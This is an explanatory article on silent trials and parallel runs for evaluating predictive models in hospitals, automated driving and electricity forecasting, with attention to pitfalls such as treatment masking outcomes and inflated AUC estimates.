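Medical researchers call a parallel run a silent trial. They freeze the model and run it on live patient data, but clinicians do not see its predictions, so they cannot affect care. *STEP* (2026), a paper on AI that reads tissue slides, cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. A silent trial can test the model's accuracy, as well as whether the data arrive, the system runs reliably and the predictions come early enough to act on.

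The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia ran a test that closely resembles a weather center's parallel run. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested P-WIN, a learned model that estimates every 30 minutes whether a child in intensive care is about to deteriorate. They counted four kinds of event, including cardiac arrest and the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube. For 90 days from January to April 2026, they compared P-WIN with two existing methods, an automated rule-based warning tool and the list of high-risk patients that staff draw up every 12 hours. An event counted as detected if an alert came 1 to 24 hours beforehand.

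| 1,005 patients, 99 events | P-WIN | Warning tool | Staff list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Admissions with alerts in which an alert correctly preceded the first event | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.21 | 0.12 | not calculated |

P-WIN raised more alerts than the tool, but it still detected 61% of events when a stricter threshold made the number of alerts equal. The staff list is a weaker comparison because staff also list children for other risks. Computing power was not an obstacle, since P-WIN ran on a single processor core.

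### When treatment hides the outcome

Clinicians already used the warning tool, so they could treat the children it flagged. If treatment prevented an event, the correct alert was recorded as a false alarm.

Suppose that 100 children would deteriorate without extra treatment. The existing tool flags 50 of them, and staff prevent the event in half of those. A new model runs silently and flags 40 of the 100, including 20 whom the tool also flagged. (All these figures are invented.)

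| | Existing tool, seen by staff | New model, silent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of the 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Events that still happen | 75 | 75 |
| Flagged, out of those 75 | 25 | 30 |
| Recorded detection rate | 33% | 40% |
| Correct alerts that look like false alarms | 25 | 10 |

The existing tool is better, but it scores worse because staff prevented some of the events it detected. Researchers cannot tell its 25 successes from false alarms, because in both cases the tool flagged a child and no event followed.

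The effect is probably too small to explain the Philadelphia result. If the tool's true detection rate is s and staff prevent a share p of the events it flags, then:

recorded detection rate = s (1 − p) / (1 − s p)

The tool could have matched P-WIN's 73% and still recorded 39% only if staff had prevented about three-quarters of the events it flagged. That seems unlikely, so P-WIN's lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

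*The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) compares how well age and hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, predicted death within 24 hours among patients at King's College Hospital in London. Age was a far stronger predictor than hemoglobin, which did no better than chance. But low hemoglobin can be a sign of bleeding, which doctors can treat, whereas they cannot treat age. A model trained on such records may learn to find the patients whom nobody can save. The comparison illustrates this problem but does not prove that treatment caused the result, since many patients have low hemoglobin for reasons that are not urgent.

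Doctors' decisions can also be part of how an outcome is defined. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used a standard definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that requires staff to have ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected therefore counts as not having it, whereas a rain gauge records rain that no forecaster expected.

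A silent trial works better when few of the flagged people get help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022, while a rental-assistance program kept choosing recipients as usual. The two methods picked mostly different people, so the developers could see what happened without help to most of the people on the list. Within a year, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, close to the 20% the developers expected. The trial took a year, and with only 100 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. The trial also could not show whether rental assistance would have kept those people housed, which the developers planned to test in a randomized trial.

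### Choosing which predictions to count

Weather centers fix the start time and lead time of each forecast they evaluate. Hospital models often produce a new score every few minutes, so researchers have to decide which scores to include in an evaluation.

Tuttle and colleagues studied version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into widely used hospital software, while it ran silently in three Boston-area hospitals. They measured its AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

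The usual evaluation method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or in the whole stay for patients who never developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 over 31,951 hospital stays, with six false alerts for every true one. Tuttle and colleagues then scored the predictions hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

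The usual method overstates performance because it uses knowledge of the outcome to choose the score, and it ignores false alarms that a patient with sepsis set off earlier in the stay. Hospitals also often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one has sounded. With eight hours of muting, the AUC was 0.53, so a hospital that saw only the 0.86 would have known little about how the alerts would perform for its nurses and doctors. The drop varies with the hospital and the method, since an earlier study of four hospital systems found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions.

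### Faults that tests on past data missed

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on past images and 0.50 in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

The main cause was the image file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The team had suspected the new patients' ages and the side of the affected kidney, but adjusting for both barely helped. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on new patients, in which the AUC was 0.91. The second trial was necessary because the team had used the first one to find the fix.

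Other trials found smaller problems. In Philadelphia, requests for patient data failed intermittently, and Tweedy and colleagues say the hospital should fix this before clinicians rely on P-WIN.

McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026), in *From prediction to practice*, predicted which patients at the University Hospital of Zurich would miss an MRI appointment. In a 13-month silent test on 5,882 appointments, the AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the data had changed. The most useful predictor had been a missing reason for the appointment. The reason was missing for about 13–15% of appointments during most of the training period, but for only 5–6% by the time the hospital used the model.

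Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested an AI system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.92 for current side effects in past notes but 0.72 in a three-month silent run on 884 new notes. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because the silent-run score also covers each side effect's severity, its cause and the doctor's certainty.

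The system cost about two cents per note to run, but people had to review all 884 notes to score it. Weather centers get most of the data they use to check forecasts from observations they need anyway. In medicine, finding out what happened can cost far more than running a second model.

Some faults appear only when people start using the system. Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic operator, gave clinicians an AI assistant that checks their decisions. Staff who watched them work found that slow computers kept the advice from arriving in time, a problem that earlier tests had not shown (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, 2025).

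### When a good prediction does not help

After the silent test, the Zurich hospital randomly chose some high-risk patients for a reminder call. Of the 274 patients selected for a call, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of the 460 in the control group. The model had found people with a higher risk than average, but the calls did not measurably change whether they attended.

Patients who answered the phone missed fewer appointments (18.4%) than those who did not (26.7%). This is weak evidence that the calls worked, because people who answer the phone may also be more likely to attend. But the trial was small, and the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the calls could still have prevented up to a quarter of the missed appointments.

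A much larger British trial, LungIMPACT, tested AI that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. The researchers switched the sorting on or off at random by day and analyzed 93,326 X-rays (*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). Sorting cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 to 34 hours, according to University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. But most of the waiting came after the report. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the time to a cancer diagnosis did not differ significantly, at 44 days with sorting and 46 without.

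*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a separate silent trial, in which a similar tool ran unseen in Britain's National Health Service. Because the trial changed nothing for patients, hospital managers could approve it as a routine evaluation, but it could not measure whether patients got a diagnosis sooner.

A tool that scores lower in a silent run can still help its users. Gallifant and colleagues followed their silent run with a randomized study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the AI. Despite its lower scores in the silent run, the AI cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. Staff also agreed with each other much more often, but their accuracy on severity grades did not improve significantly, so some of the extra agreement may come from staff accepting the same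 AI mistakes.

Scores can mislead even after a model enters use. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients and keep or even improve its AUC. In their example, a hospital stops giving radiotherapy to cancer patients whom a model expects to die soon, but those patients have fast-growing tumors, which respond best to it. With invented numbers:

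| Patients alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumors | 50% | 20% |

The model now separates the two groups better than before because it has led the hospital to withhold a treatment that worked. Conversely, a model that prompts effective treatment can appear to get worse, because the treatment prevents the events the model predicts. A hospital therefore cannot monitor a model after launch by its accuracy alone, though a weather center largely can.

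### Automated driving

A car can run a new driving system in the background while a person drives. This is a good test of the system's predictions, such as whether a cyclist will turn left, because the outcome is known within seconds. But nobody sees how traffic would have responded if the system had braked when the driver did not, so the system's driving is poorly tested.

The same gap appears when a safety driver takes over from an automated car. The driver may have prevented a crash or stepped in unnecessarily. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) cites figures showing that drivers start 77% of takeovers themselves, without a system failure. It proposes continuing the drive in simulation from the moment of takeover, with the automated system in control, to see whether it would have coped. The result depends on the simulated traffic, whose drivers may not react as real ones would.

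Developers of self-driving cars cannot rely on one kind of test. Engineers from several companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) described combining simulation, closed test tracks and public roads, with human driving as one of the baselines. Serious crashes, like record-breaking weather, are too rare to assess in a short trial.

### Electricity demand

Electricity demand forecasting is the closest comparison to weather forecasting. Two models can forecast demand for every hour side by side, and meters show the true demand within a day. The forecasts can also take little computing. *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025) describes a model that forecasts the next day's demand at every studied point in a transmission network in under a second on one GPU. It suggests that a grid operator could first run the model in parallel with its current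 system.

*TriForecaster* (2025) describes a model in live use that has forecast demand for 17 cities, with more than 110 million people, since June 2024. On average it has been 1.6% more accurate than the previous model, and its developers estimate that it saves about $300,000 a day.

A forecast can affect electricity demand more than it can affect the weather. If an operator expects a dangerous peak and pays factories to cut their use, the peak does not come and a correct forecast looks too high. The operator knows when it has done this, so it can score those hours separately. Two demand models that use the same temperature forecast can also fail together, as can two weather models that start from the same analysis.

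Average error is also a poor guide to electricity demand forecasts. Suppose demand is 50 gigawatts, and one model forecasts 51 and the other 49. Both are wrong by 2%, but the lower forecast could leave the operator a gigawatt short. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) proposes measuring the reserve capacity needed to cover 99.5% of such shortfalls. A model could reduce that figure by always forecasting too high, so the paper also proposes measuring how often a model forecasts too high.

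### What carries over from weather

| Practice at weather centers | Use in other fields |
|---|---|
| Run a frozen version on live data | Carries over unchanged |
| Test data feeds, timing and round-the-clock operation | Carries over unchanged |
| Keep the existing system running | Carries over unchanged |
| Score old and new systems on the same cases | Works for electricity demand, but misleads where people act on the old system's alerts |
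| Let forecasters use the candidate before the handoff | Ends the silence in a hospital, so staff can try the model on past cases instead |
| Infer the benefit from scores | Needs a randomized or staged rollout |
| Keep scoring after the handoff | Needs a comparison group that continues without the model |

Trials can randomize by day, clinician or site instead of by patient. LungIMPACT switched its AI on or off by day, and Penda gave the assistant to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. In a stepped-wedge trial, wards or hospitals start using a model at different, randomly chosen times, so all of them eventually get it and those still waiting serve as the comparison.

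When researchers can't randomize, they can compare patients whose scores fell just above and just below the alert threshold, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Simply comparing results before and after a launch is less reliable. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, includes a study in which mortality appeared to fall after a model's launch, but the evidence became inconclusive when the researchers accounted for changes in a comparison group.

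These substitutes need many more cases than a parallel run. A weather center can score both models on every forecast, whereas each patient in a randomized trial receives only one kind of care. About 5% of admissions in the Philadelphia trial included an event of the kind being counted. A trial would need about 13,500 admissions, or roughly three years of patients at that unit, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%. The silent trial compared the three warning methods in 90 days, but showing that P-WIN prevents harm would probably require several hospitals.
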